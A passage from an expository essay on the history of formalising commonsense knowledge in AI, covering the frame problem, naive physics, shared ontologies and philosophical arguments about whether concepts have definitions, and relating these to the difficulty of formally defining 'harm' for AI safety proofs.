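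The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that the field was very productive until the late 1990s and found solutions to its main representation problems. Some of these solutions are partial. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) covers indirect effects for theories written in a restricted form. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan used a different formalism, the event calculus, to handle indirect effects, uncertain outcomes, gradual change and simultaneous actions. Simultaneous actions matter when, for example, two people lift a table with a glass of water on it, because lifting both ends together has a different result from lifting one end and then the other.

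Researchers tested these methods largely on a shared set of short stories, such as the Stolen Car and the Walking Turkey. The frame problem is therefore "solved" only in the sense that an author who already knows what affects what can state it briefly and get the right conclusions.

### When to stop thinking

Philosophers were more interested in how anyone knows what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose the robot with the teacup stores a list of everything it believes, including the temperature, the date and the colour of the teapot, and has to update the list after moving the cup. Checking every belief after every movement would take far too long if the robot knew as much as a person. Most symbolic programs changed only the beliefs an action obviously affected, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. This is fast, but a robot that didn't check its belief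 about the spoon could wrongly keep the spoon listed as in the cupboard.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no rule could settle in advance which beliefs to check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, working out the consequences of an action is like testing a scientific theory, because anything one knows might turn out to be relevant. He called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

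Fast searching doesn't answer Fodor's question of how to know which properties to include. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins matter to the task. The successor state axioms don't answer the question either, because they give the correct consequences only for the properties that somebody has already included.

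Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked the obvious reply that context determines what is relevant. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could list the relevant facts for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. It could do that only by noticing the relevant features of its surroundings, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer faces "a regress of contexts".

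Cyc's microtheories are the largest attempt to write such contexts down, and even trained people were slow to choose among them. This shows people supplying the judgment that Dreyfus thought rules could not supply, though it doesn't prove him right.

### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia. Researchers justified it by observing that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor invented the *fridgeon*, which is any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an enormous number of facts.

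Logicians have a good answer to the technical side of this. A single axiom defines a particle as a fridgeon in a situation if and only if the fridge is on in that situation, so a program never has to update the particles separately.

Fodor's point was about the choice of predicates, though. "Most things stay the same" is true only if one describes the world with sensible predicates, and logic doesn't determine which predicates are sensible. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point with the predicate *grue*, which applies to green things before a certain time and blue things after it. An object can't stay both green and grue past that time. If an author includes grue among the properties that persist by default, green objects will stay grue by turning blue in some acceptable sets of conclusions.

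The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and AI accepts that grue is a genuine problem for formal solutions but considers it peripheral, because nobody would include such a predicate in practice. Authors choose a small set of properties they consider important, much as statisticians choose variables. The entry adds that there seems to be no systematic account of how to make that choice. Common sense is enough for toy problems, but it may not be enough for a safety specification that limits how much an AI system may change the world, because the amount of change depends on which properties someone decided to count.

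### How much the wider problem matters

One reply to Fodor is that people don't solve his problem either. Novice chess players miss the consequences of their own moves even though they have all the information they need. A theory of *bounded rationality*, which allows for limited time and computing power, would let a program stop early and sometimes be wrong, as people do. Fodor answered, correctly, that this doesn't explain how to decide when to stop. But the reply does lower the standard, because a program can be as good as a person without a guarantee that it has considered everything relevant.

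Engineers reply more simply that they want useful programs, not a theory of the mind. The entry on logic and AI argues that the philosophers' version of the frame problem quickly becomes indistinguishable from formalising all of common sense, and loses touch with the new logical problems that AI researchers had discovered. For example, $20 in a wallet will probably still be there after a trip to the shop, but $20 left on the shop counter may not be. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of people, which a logic of action was never supposed to supply.

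Dreyfus would respond that the engineers succeeded in narrow areas, such as chess, where somebody had already fixed the list of relevant facts. People do recognise contexts, so the regress must stop somewhere, and he thought it stops at a background familiarity with the world that isn't made of stored statements. But he didn't explain how this familiarity picks out what is relevant, so his argument counts against explicit rules without establishing what would work better.

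Human standards, which allow for occasional oversights, are harder to accept for a safety proof. A robot that sometimes forgets a spoon may be good enough, but a proof that an action is safe is useless if it omits a fatal consequence.

### What the new notation left alone

Defects of notation led to the thousands of frame axioms and to the false conclusions that the gun unloaded itself and that the battery died when the driver turned the key. Everyone knew the facts, and researchers found ways to state them. Choosing the predicates and making the lists of causes complete are separate problems that a better logic doesn't solve.

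Successor state axioms make some omissions more dangerous. With only the original effect axioms, a program could conclude nothing about an object's colour after someone moved it. But if a successor state axiom for colour leaves out dropping an object into a pot of paint, the program can prove that the object keeps its old colour. Similarly, if an axiom for harm lists the actions that can harm a person but leaves out withholding food, a program can prove that withholding food harms nobody.

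A safety proof needs axioms of this kind because it has to establish what a system's actions will not do. Engineers can avoid judging relevance during the proof by fixing the list of properties in advance, as the shuttle's programmers did. The shuttle's engineers could list the switches and wires in its control system because people had designed it, but they could not make a comparable list of the ways an action can harm someone.

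## Small theories of liquids and eggs, and other shared ontologies

Some researchers hoped that experts could formalise one small part of everyday life thoroughly, even though bathwater and eggs, unlike the shuttle, have no designer who could list their parts. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, who had helped to name the frame problem, proposed such a formalisation of what untrained people know about physical things. He called his plan the Naive Physics Manifesto.

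### Hayes and the bathwater

Hayes thought researchers wrote programs too early. When a program works, its author easily concludes that the axioms behind it are right, even if they contain compromises made only to get it running. He wanted to put off programming until a theory covered the whole range of everyday physical events in reasonable detail.

He also wanted the theory to be *dense*, with many axioms for each concept, because a symbol that appears in only one or two axioms could stand for almost anything. Hayes expected the concepts to fall into clusters, such as support, measuring scales, and liquids. Each member of a committee would formalise one cluster, and they would meet occasionally to fit the pieces together.

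Hayes worked on liquids himself. They are harder to keep track of than solids, because it isn't obvious what counts as the same liquid. A river stays the same river although the water in it keeps changing. If someone spills a glass of water, the glass is empty and there is a new puddle, but it is the same water. Hayes's solution lets a program identify a liquid in both ways, as whatever fills a certain container or as a particular piece of liquid that it follows from place to place.

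He also introduced *histories*, which are regions of space and time together. One example is the water in a bath from when someone turns on the tap until the water reaches the rim. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) explains that many useful inferences are easy to state in terms of histories, but that the theory then needs axioms to guarantee that all the required histories exist.

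One of Hayes's inferences was that if water keeps flowing into a bath with the plug in, the bath will eventually overflow. A simplified version of the argument needs two axioms:

```
(1)  ∀c ∀t  Amount(c, t) ≤ Capacity(c)
(2)  ∀c ∀s ∀t [ Before(s, t) →
                Amount(c, t) = Amount(c, s) + In(c, s, t) − Out(c, s, t) ]
```

A container never holds more than its capacity (axiom 1), and the amount in it changes between times s and t only by what flows in and out (axiom 2). Suppose a bath with a capacity of 150 litres is empty at time s, and 160 litres have flowed in by time t. It can hold at most 150 litres, so at least 10 must have flowed out. If the plug is in and there are no leaks, that water must have gone over the rim.

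"Eventually" also depends on the axioms ruling out a flow that slows down too quickly. If the tap delivered 75 litres in the first minute, and then half as much each minute as in the minute before, water would flow in for ever but the total would never exceed 150 litres.

### Whose physics?

The committee never met, and only about a dozen researchers, even on a generous count, did the kind of work Hayes had in mind. The project was large and people had other things to do, but those who tried it also had trouble with the word "naive".

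If the theory describes what untrained people believe, someone has to find out what they believe. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is *in* the room. It is also unclear how general the rules should be. Everyone who bakes knows that rolling the dough thinner makes more biscuits. This follows from the more general rule that volume equals area times average thickness, but many people would call that rule school mathematics. Beliefs can also be false. A siphon seems impossible to most people who have never seen one, so a faithful theory of their beliefs would rule siphons out.

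Later researchers mostly stopped trying to describe beliefs. They accepted any theory that gave the answers people agree on, and worked on *microworlds*, each covering a small range of physical behaviour. Davis (2017) lists some results. One theory is enough to prove that a blade that starts outside an object can't carve a completely enclosed cavity in it. Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, shows from only a rough description of two containers' shapes and movements that someone can pour liquid from one into the other.

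These theories simplify a great deal. In the theory of cutting, whenever a blade separates even a tiny piece from an object, the object ceases to exist and two new ones replace it. Cutting a splinter off a table therefore destroys the table. This doesn't affect the proof about cavities, but it would matter to anyone using the same axioms to decide whether a person had damaged or destroyed a table.

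Davis's example of fish in a lake shows how much work a short inference takes. A biology textbook describes a lake whose water level falls until it becomes two lakes, separating the fish into two populations. To prove that fish from different populations can't come into contact, Davis uses eight premises about the fish and the lakes, and he leaves out the general axioms about space and motion that the proof also needs. One of the eight is that a fish is always inside a lake, which he admits is "something of a cheat" because a fish out of water exists for a while before it dies. The textbook's point is also about breeding, so the theory should cover later generations and fish that breed without touching. He estimates that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

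Physics is one of the better-developed areas. Davis judges that only the representation of time is close to solved, and that researchers know little about how to represent everyday knowledge of social institutions. Many harms, such as fraud or wrongful dismissal, depend on those institutions.

### Eleven ways to crack an egg

In 1997 Davis contributed a harder test to *Problem Page*, a collection of challenge problems maintained by Miller and Morgenstern. A cook hits a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the halves of the shell apart. The contents fall in with the yolk unbroken, and the cook is left holding the shell. A theory should explain why this works and what happens in eleven variants. The cook might hit the egg very fast or very slowly, press it steadily against the bowl, or crack it and then try to peel it. The bowl might be made of paper or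 soft clay, be smaller than the egg, or be upside down. The cook might also use a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M.

The variants stop authors from writing axioms that fit only the original story. A first attempt might use McCarthy's predicate for abnormality:

```
∀e ∀b ∀s [ RawEgg(e) ∧ Bowl(b) ∧ ¬Ab(e, b, s)
           → Cracked(e, Result(Hit(e, b), s)) ]
```

An author can add an axiom that paper bowls are abnormal and another for clay bowls, but neither helps with a foil bowl. A better rule would be that a shell cracks if the impact is stronger than the shell can bear and the bowl doesn't give way first. This rule covers speed, paper, clay and coconuts together, but it requires a theory of force and strength. Handling the upside-down bowl requires a theory of where liquids go, and handling a peeled raw egg requires a theory of how its contents hold together. Miller and Morgenstern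 ask for reusable core theories like these, and warn that anyone who meets no difficulty should suspect their own solution.

Three logicians published solutions. Vladimir Lifschitz presented his in 1998 as an exercise in commonsense reasoning. Leora Morgenstern's, from 2001, filled 52 journal pages. In her abstract on PhilArchive, she calls her solution "mid-sized", larger than toy problems such as the Yale shooting problem but much smaller than Cyc, and says that this size allows for reusable core theories. Shanahan published a 25-page solution using the event calculus in 2004, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*. He complained that most researchers in the field invented new logics but made little effort to describe the everyday world with them.

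All three used logics of action, which are good for recording what is true before and after each step but less suited to describing what happens in between. Morgenstern herself remarked that the flow of liquid from the egg into the bowl was difficult to describe. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, judged all three solutions brittle when the story changed. But they were promoting a rival method and did not compare the solutions on each variant of the story, so their verdict is weak evidence of how well each one could handle changes.

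Their own program, Slick, simulates the physics instead. It represents an eggshell as 60 particles connected by 90 springy joins, each of which snaps if it stretches too far. When the egg hits a table, some of the joins snap and a crack spreads along the shell, although nobody wrote a rule about cracks. Changing the speed, or the bowl's shape or material, only requires changing some numbers. Johnston and Williams also found it easier to notice what they had left out. They realized they had forgotten friction when an egg slid across the floor forever, whereas a missing axiom in a logical theory has no such visible effect.

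Simulation has its own weaknesses. Like other simulators, Slick needs a complete starting position, and its developers found adjusting the numbers tedious. Davis points out that a simulator would have to track every grain of sand to show that the sand stays in a closed can when someone shakes it. Somebody also has to decide what to call the result. Johnston and Williams defined "cracked" as having at least one broken join, which puts a hairline crack in the same category as a shell in two halves.

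Thirty years after the manifesto, specialists could, with great effort, write a formal theory of an egg and a bowl, but nobody had combined such theories into the larger one Hayes wanted. One practical reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that large sets of axioms raise the same problems of testing and teamwork as large software projects.

### McDermott changes his mind

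By then Drew McDermott, one of the leading logicists, as supporters of this approach were called, had given it up. He had helped to invent one of the nonmonotonic logics of 1980 and to discover the Yale shooting problem. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he argued that the plan rested on a mistake about thinking.

Hayes and McCarthy wanted to write down what people know before deciding how a program would use it. McDermott argued that without a program to run, the only way to test their axioms is to see what can be deduced from them. That is a good test only if deduction makes up a large part of thinking, and he didn't believe it did.

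Someone who finds an empty soda cup might conclude that a person drank the soda, but this doesn't follow, since somebody might have poured it away. Finding the best explanation is different from deducing consequences. Planning isn't deduction either, because people rarely prove that their plans will work. McDermott considered several ways to rescue the approach, including nonmonotonic logic, and found none of them good enough. He concluded with regret that researchers would have to write programs without first having an independent theory of the knowledge the programs should contain.

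McCarthy disagreed in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written before the paper came out. He accepted that explaining the cup takes more than deduction, but said that deduction is an essential part of it, for instance in working out that drinking the soda would leave the cup empty. He also thought that people do something very like proving that a plan will work, but within a simplified model of the situation. They need other kinds of reasoning to choose the model and to become convinced that it is close enough to the world.

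His example was finding the height of a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing the fall. The formula s = ½gt² gives about 44 metres for a three-second fall. But the formula doesn't specify that it applies to barometers and not to feathers, or that the watch should start when the barometer leaves the hand, so that knowledge has to come from common sense.

McCarthy thought Hayes's manifesto was "on the wrong track", and believed that basing everything on histories made most everyday reasoning needlessly complicated. He still defended logic because he saw no alternative, and he challenged its critics to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who tried would end up reintroducing most of logic.

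Jon Doyle, who had invented the 1980 logic with McDermott, took a middle position in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). He agreed that deduction plays only a small role in reasoning. Anyone's beliefs imply endless conclusions, most of which are not worth drawing. Which ones are worth drawing depends on what the person wants, so two people with the same beliefs could reason well or badly depending on their motives. But Doyle thought McDermott was too pessimistic in concluding that researchers had to start by programming. They could still write a specification first, as long as it covered preferences and plans as well as facts.

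David Israel, another critic of the logicists' claims, had made a related distinction in 1980 between what follows from a set of statements and what a person should believe. Logic determines only the first, because someone who derives an absurd conclusion may do better to give up a premise. On this view, logic isn't a theory of how people change their minds, so the fact that they seldom reason by deduction is no objection to it.

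McDermott's claim about thinking has held up well, but McCarthy has lost his bet for general common sense. Programs now do well on the Winograd schema challenge, a pronoun-resolution test that was supposed to require common sense, without storing that common sense as explicit statements. McDermott's worry about testing also looks justified, since the forgotten friction in Slick was discovered only when it was run.

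His argument has much less force against a safety proof. Engineers who prove that a system will not cause harm aren't trying to imitate human thought, so it doesn't matter how much of human thought is deductive. They still have to judge whether their model fits the world, and McCarthy agreed that this takes more than deduction. McCarthy also added a condition to his old reply to Bar-Hillel about "at". A formal term may lack some meanings of the ordinary word, provided that nobody brings those meanings back later without changing the axioms. Readers would break this condition if they took a proof about a technical predicate called "harm" as a promise about harm in general.

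### Vocabularies that people use

Other projects asked less of each concept, or less of the reasoning. The table compares four of them.

| Resource | Contents | Approximate size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Axioms for general and specialised concepts | 25,000 terms, 80,000 axioms | Research on ontologies and automated reasoning |
| Open Mind Common Sense | Simple English sentences from volunteers | 1 million sentences | Raw material for ConceptNet |
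| ConceptNet | Labelled links between words and phrases | 21 million links in 2017 | Improving language software |
| SNOMED CT | Medical concepts, many with formal definitions | Over 350,000 concepts | Recording and searching patient data |

SUMO, first published in 2001, is the closest of the four to Cyc. It is an *upper ontology*, meaning it starts from very general categories, such as "process" and "object", to which other people can attach more specialised vocabularies. It is free, and its axioms are rich enough for a theorem prover to draw substantial conclusions. But Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, point out that SUMO and similar ontologies were not built for any specific user task.

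From 1999, Open Mind's organisers at MIT instead asked volunteers on the web to type in simple facts, and ConceptNet turned sentences like these into links such as "knife – used for – cutting". Volunteers didn't have to learn logic, so the collection grew quickly and cheaply. But the links have no quantifiers, exceptions or conditions. Johnston and Williams observe that such a resource might suggest tools for breaking an egg but can't work out what would happen to a particular egg. ConceptNet was still useful, because software that looks for related ideas can tolerate a few bad links.

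SNOMED CT is in daily use in clinics and hospitals in dozens of countries. Many of its concepts have full definitions. In simplified form, one of them is:

```
∀x [ Appendicitis(x) ↔ Disease(x)
                       ∧ ∃y ( Site(x, y) ∧ Appendix(y) )
                       ∧ ∃z ( Change(x, z) ∧ Inflammation(z) ) ]
```

Appendicitis is defined as a disease that is located in an appendix and involves inflammation. A program can use such definitions to sort concepts into a hierarchy, so that a search for inflammatory diseases also finds patients whose doctors recorded appendicitis. The logic is deliberately weak, with no "not" or "or", so that a computer can classify hundreds of thousands of concepts quickly.

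The definition works partly because it leaves doctors to make the hard judgement of whether a patient has inflammation. SNOMED CT doesn't define "inflammation" in terms of anything simpler. When doctors or software companies disagree about what a code should mean, an international organisation owned by member countries can decide and publish a new version.

General rules can go wrong even when inference is weak. An earlier version of SNOMED CT implied that amputating a finger was a kind of hand amputation. Its builders had represented body parts so that whatever affects a part also affects the whole. That is right for infections, since an infection of the finger is an infection of the hand, but wrong for amputations. Cyc had much the same error when it treated a melted statue like melted bronze. In a medical vocabulary, specialists can find such an error and correct it for everyone who uses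 the vocabulary.

SNOMED CT has a limited subject, an institution that fixes meanings, and inferences simple enough to check. ConceptNet could do without a limited subject or such an institution because its mistakes had only minor consequences. The shuttle program applied stronger inference, but to a machine that its engineers understood completely. A formal definition of harm for a general-purpose AI system would have to meet three requirements that none of these successful systems had to meet together. It would have to cover a very broad subject, support strong inferences and be right when mistakes have serious consequences.

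### The call for another try

In 2025, more than 50 researchers met at a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss a new shared store of knowledge. Chaudhri and colleagues, including Lifschitz and Morgenstern, wrote the resulting proposal. They want knowledge that people can inspect and verify, because language models contain an enormous amount of implicit knowledge but there are no formal guarantees about how they use it. Robot builders currently write the everyday knowledge their machines need from scratch for each project.

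The proposal is meant to avoid Cyc's isolation. The resource would be open source and run by a nonprofit foundation, and engineers could install a module of knowledge as easily as a software library. Each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it holds. The researchers also want to organise the collection around practical tasks and spend less time debating ideal representations.

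They expect language models to do much of the drafting and people to check the results. That would ease the labour shortage that held up Hayes's committee, but the checking requires the skill to tell a good axiom from a merely plausible one. They credit some of the best earlier work to a few "ontological prodigies", including Hayes and Davis, and report that the field is losing students and academic posts.

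Their list of open problems also includes some of the old difficulties. "The bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" use the same verb for two different relations. People easily tell them apart from the surrounding words, but Chaudhri and colleagues say that existing formal theories offer no comparable way to do so.

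## Whether everyday concepts have definitions at all

English speakers easily tell the two uses of "contains" apart, but few could write down the rule they follow, and there may not be one. If there isn't, the theories of eggs and statues would never have been completed, even with more labour and better notation, because the concepts have no complete definitions.

Until the 1950s, philosophers mostly assumed that everyday concepts have definitions, and psychologists mostly did until the 1970s. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) calls this view the classical theory, on which most concepts consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. The usual example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried adult man. The theory explains how children learn a concept (they assemble its conditions), how people apply it (they check the conditions) and why anyone who hears that Smith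 is a bachelor can infer that Smith is a man. It would also suit programmers, who could translate the conditions into logic. But even with "bachelor", it is unclear whether the word applies to the Pope, or to an unmarried man who has lived with his partner for years.

### Games, painting and knowledge

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody can define "game". People play patience without competing against anyone, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein saw only overlapping similarities among games, like the nose or walk that some members of a family share, and he called this *family resemblance*. If four games have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with its neighbour, but no feature is common to all four.

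Wittgenstein's counterexamples refute the definitions he considered, but someone might still find a better one. Family resemblance doesn't rule out a definition in the logical sense. If four games have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, then "has AB, or BC, or CD, or DE" is necessary and sufficient for being one of those four games. But that list doesn't help us classify a game invented later.

Jerry Fodor, who also posed the problem of the fridgeons, tried to define the verb "paint" and allowed himself the noun "paint" to do it with:

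| Proposed definition of "x paints y" | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| x covers y with paint | A paint factory explodes and covers some spectators |
| x is an agent who covers y's surface with paint | Someone kicks over a bucket and covers their new shoes |
| The agent also does it intentionally | Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, but he was painting a picture on it |
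| Covering y with paint is also the agent's main intention | Michelangelo dips his brush to cover its tip with paint |

Laurence and Margolis suspect that "Michelangelo painted his brush" may be odd to say but not false. Each definition also handles more cases than the one before, so the last one could be good enough for a program that only needs to be right most of the time, but not for a safety proof.

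The longest search of this kind concerns knowledge. Many philosophers once accepted that to know something is to have a justified true belief:

```
∀x ∀p [ Knows(x, p) ↔ True(p) ∧ Believes(x, p) ∧ Justified(x, p) ]
```

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and philosophers have since produced many more. In one of them, Henry watches the Wimbledon men's final on television, sees McEnroe beat Connors, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. Henry doesn't know that the cameras have failed and the broadcaster is showing last year's match, or that McEnroe is beating Connors again this year. His belief is true and justified, but most people would deny that he knows it. Philosophers have tried adding further conditions for decades, but all the resulting definitions are disputed.

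Gettier's cases show that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge, but they don't show that any of them is unnecessary. Nobody can know something false, so proving that Connors lost is enough to prove that Henry doesn't know that Connors won. A safety proof could work in the same way. If every harm must meet some condition, engineers can prove an action harmless by proving that it doesn't meet that condition, even if many harmless actions also meet it. They would still need a condition that holds for every harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

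### What the typicality experiments measured

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people don't treat all members of a category alike. She asked them to rate items as examples of fruit, from 1 (best) to 7. Apples scored 1.3, plums 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People are also quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical members. The classical theory doesn't predict any of this, since an olive that meets the conditions for being a fruit meets them as fully as an apple does.

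Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea on six categories, including furniture, vehicles and weapons. They took 20 members of each and gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the total score of its attributes. This total correlated strongly with other people's ratings of how typical the item was, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

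In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Even the attribute that all the fruits shared, "you eat it", applies to many other things. People who heard about the results often insisted that there must be many common attributes, although they couldn't name any without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis attributed this belief to people thinking only of typical members, such as cars and buses in the case of vehicles. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2.

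However, a list that a student writes in 90 seconds is a poor source for a definition. Rosch and Mervis counted no attributes in common among the five least typical weapons, which were poison, scissors, words, a foot and a screwdriver. But people can use all five to hurt someone, so the count evidently missed something that a definition would include.

Psychologists later developed *prototype theory*, in which something belongs to a category if it has enough of the category's usual features. One simple measure of similarity counts the features a thing shares with the category and subtracts those that only one of them has. Laurence and Margolis apply it to six features of birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. A robin has all six and scores 6. A chicken has only one, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4.

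This score works as a measure of typicality but is a poor test of membership. On the same six features, a small insect-eating bat scores 3 − 3 = 0, so any threshold low enough to include the chicken also includes the bat. Adding feathers to the list would help exclude bats, but a plucked chicken has none and is still a bird. People also don't think Tina Turner was any less of a grandmother because she didn't fit the stereotype of having grey hair and baking cookies.

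Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) gave the most damaging reply to the typicality evidence in *What some concepts might not be*. They repeated Rosch's experiments with concepts that do have definitions, such as "even number", and got the same pattern. People rated 8 a better even number than 34 and were quicker to confirm that it was even. A new group, asked whether being an odd number was a matter of degree, judged the concept to be well defined but still gave graded ratings. Typicality ratings therefore can't show that a concept lacks a definition.

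Asking people directly about membership provides better evidence. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to a category, then asked again two weeks later. According to a psychology text quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit, but on under 3% of the clear ones. So some everyday categories have unclear edges, but a definition can have them too. "A cat that is black" correctly defines "black cat", and a very dark grey cat is a borderline case of both.

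### Definitions in the head

Other experiments tested whether people use definitions when they process words. "Convince" seems to mean "cause to believe". If people store it that way, it should take more mental work to understand than "believe". The psychologist Walter Kintsch asked people to follow the meaning of sentences while listening for a particular speech sound. Earlier work had shown that people detect the sound more slowly just after a rare word. Kintsch found no such delay after words with supposedly more complex definitions.

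In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) reported experiments on one class of supposed definitions and argued that theories without definitions better explain reference, inference, comprehension and learning. Pitt (1999) observed that many researchers came to treat the paper as settling the matter. Laurence and Margolis are more cautious, because people might process a familiar definition as a single unit, in which case a test like Kintsch's would not detect its complexity.

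A concept can have a definition even if nobody has that definition in their head. People once blamed smallpox on evil spirits or bad blood, yet they were talking about the same disease that doctors later traced to its real cause. Chemists can define gold by its atomic number, which most people who wear gold rings have never thought about. But these examples also make it less likely that anyone could define harm just by asking people what they mean by the word.

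### Cases that nobody has met

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that even a definition that works perfectly now can fail when a new kind of case appears. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses his examples, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nothing in how people have used the word "cat" settles whether it still applies. Waismann called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "tall" more precise by agreeing that it means at least 1.835 metres for a man. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know what the next doubtful case will be.

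This has also happened outside philosophers' stories, to the word "mother". The woman who produced the egg was always the woman who gave birth, until reproductive technology made it possible for them to be different women. The word had never been vague, but no amount of study would have revealed which woman was the "real" mother. People coined the terms "biological mother" and "gestational mother" instead.

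Waismann also used gold as an example, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test but emitted a new kind of radiation. This case is weaker, because scientists might find out whether the substance was gold. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a paper that traces the idea to Wittgenstein, criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about what people can know.

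A concept with open texture can still have a definition that is good enough for a purpose, and Shapiro and Roberts say that science and law routinely produce such definitions. People can also deal with a new case when it arises. That is less reassuring if a proof has to cover the future actions of a powerful AI system, because the system might invent the technology that creates the new case and act before anyone has decided how to classify the result.

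### Replacing a concept

All these arguments assume that a definition has to match ordinary usage, but the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought it often shouldn't. In 1950 he described *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. The new concept has to be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as those aims allow. Zoologists did this with "fish", which once covered more or less any animal that lives in water. Their narrower concept leaves out whales, and they can say far more about the animals that remain.

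P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. Zoologists could redefine "fish" without causing problems because nobody was relying on the old meaning, but people who rely on a safety proof care about the old meaning of "harm".

Law provides the best examples of exact substitutes with serious consequences, and computer scientists have turned some of them into programs. Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, spent two months in the summer of 1983 translating about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, without expert legal help. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) estimated that the complete program would have about 500 rules. They ran a part of about 150 rules covering how people acquire citizenship.

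In simplified form, the Act's opening provision becomes:

```
∀x ∀d [ BornInUK(x) ∧ BornOn(x, d) ∧ OnOrAfter(d, Commencement)
        ∧ ∃z ( Parent(z, x, d) ∧ ( Citizen(z, d) ∨ Settled(z, d) ) )
        → BecomesCitizen(x, d) ]
```

A child born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect becomes a citizen at birth if a parent is a citizen or is settled there. The program works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it searches for rules that would make him one, then for rules that would establish their conditions, until it reaches plain facts, such as his date of birth, that it prompts the user to enter.

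The work was easier than Cyc's because Parliament had already written the rules down. Parliament could also give words meanings that differed from ordinary usage. Under the Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children. Since a child could become legitimate when its parents married, the programmers had to add a date to "parent" and change every rule that used the term.

Sergot and colleagues didn't try to define terms that the Act left undefined, including "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Instead, the program could assume that the condition held and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This worked neatly because such phrases appeared only at the lowest level of detail, where there was nothing further to work out. Where the Act gave a government minister discretion, they added a condition that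 the minister had decided to use it.

The rule on abandoned babies caused more trouble. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies. Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so a careless translation concludes that neither parent qualifies and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose. The programmers rewrote the rule so that it excluded a baby only after someone had identified both parents and established that neither qualified. In doing so, they noticed that the Act had no provision for parents who turn up later and don't qualify.

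The programmers also struggled with *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. One clause covers a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". It isn't obvious how much else to imagine being different if he had lived, so the programmers worked out what the drafters probably meant and wrote separate rules for people who had died, which they called "extremely tedious".

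The program was an experiment, and its builders tried it on only a limited number of cases. It still shows that people can write an exact, usable definition of a very important concept, given the same institutional support and human judgement that SNOMED CT has.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why such judgement is hard to eliminate. He held that general words have a core of clear cases and a surrounding area in which judges have to choose. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. The encyclopedia article *Friedrich Waismann* notes that Hart took up the idea of open texture from Waismann. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even clear cases can need judgement. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a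 war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, so someone has to ask what the rule is for, and a sharper definition of "vehicle" wouldn't help.

Parliament could define "vehicle" to cover bicycles and exempt memorials, and courts could deal with the cases it missed. A system acting under a formal rule against harm would also need a way to handle missed cases, such as a requirement to stop and ask people. That could work for the equivalent of "good character" if those people had time to answer and understood the action well enough to judge it.

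### What kind of concept harm is

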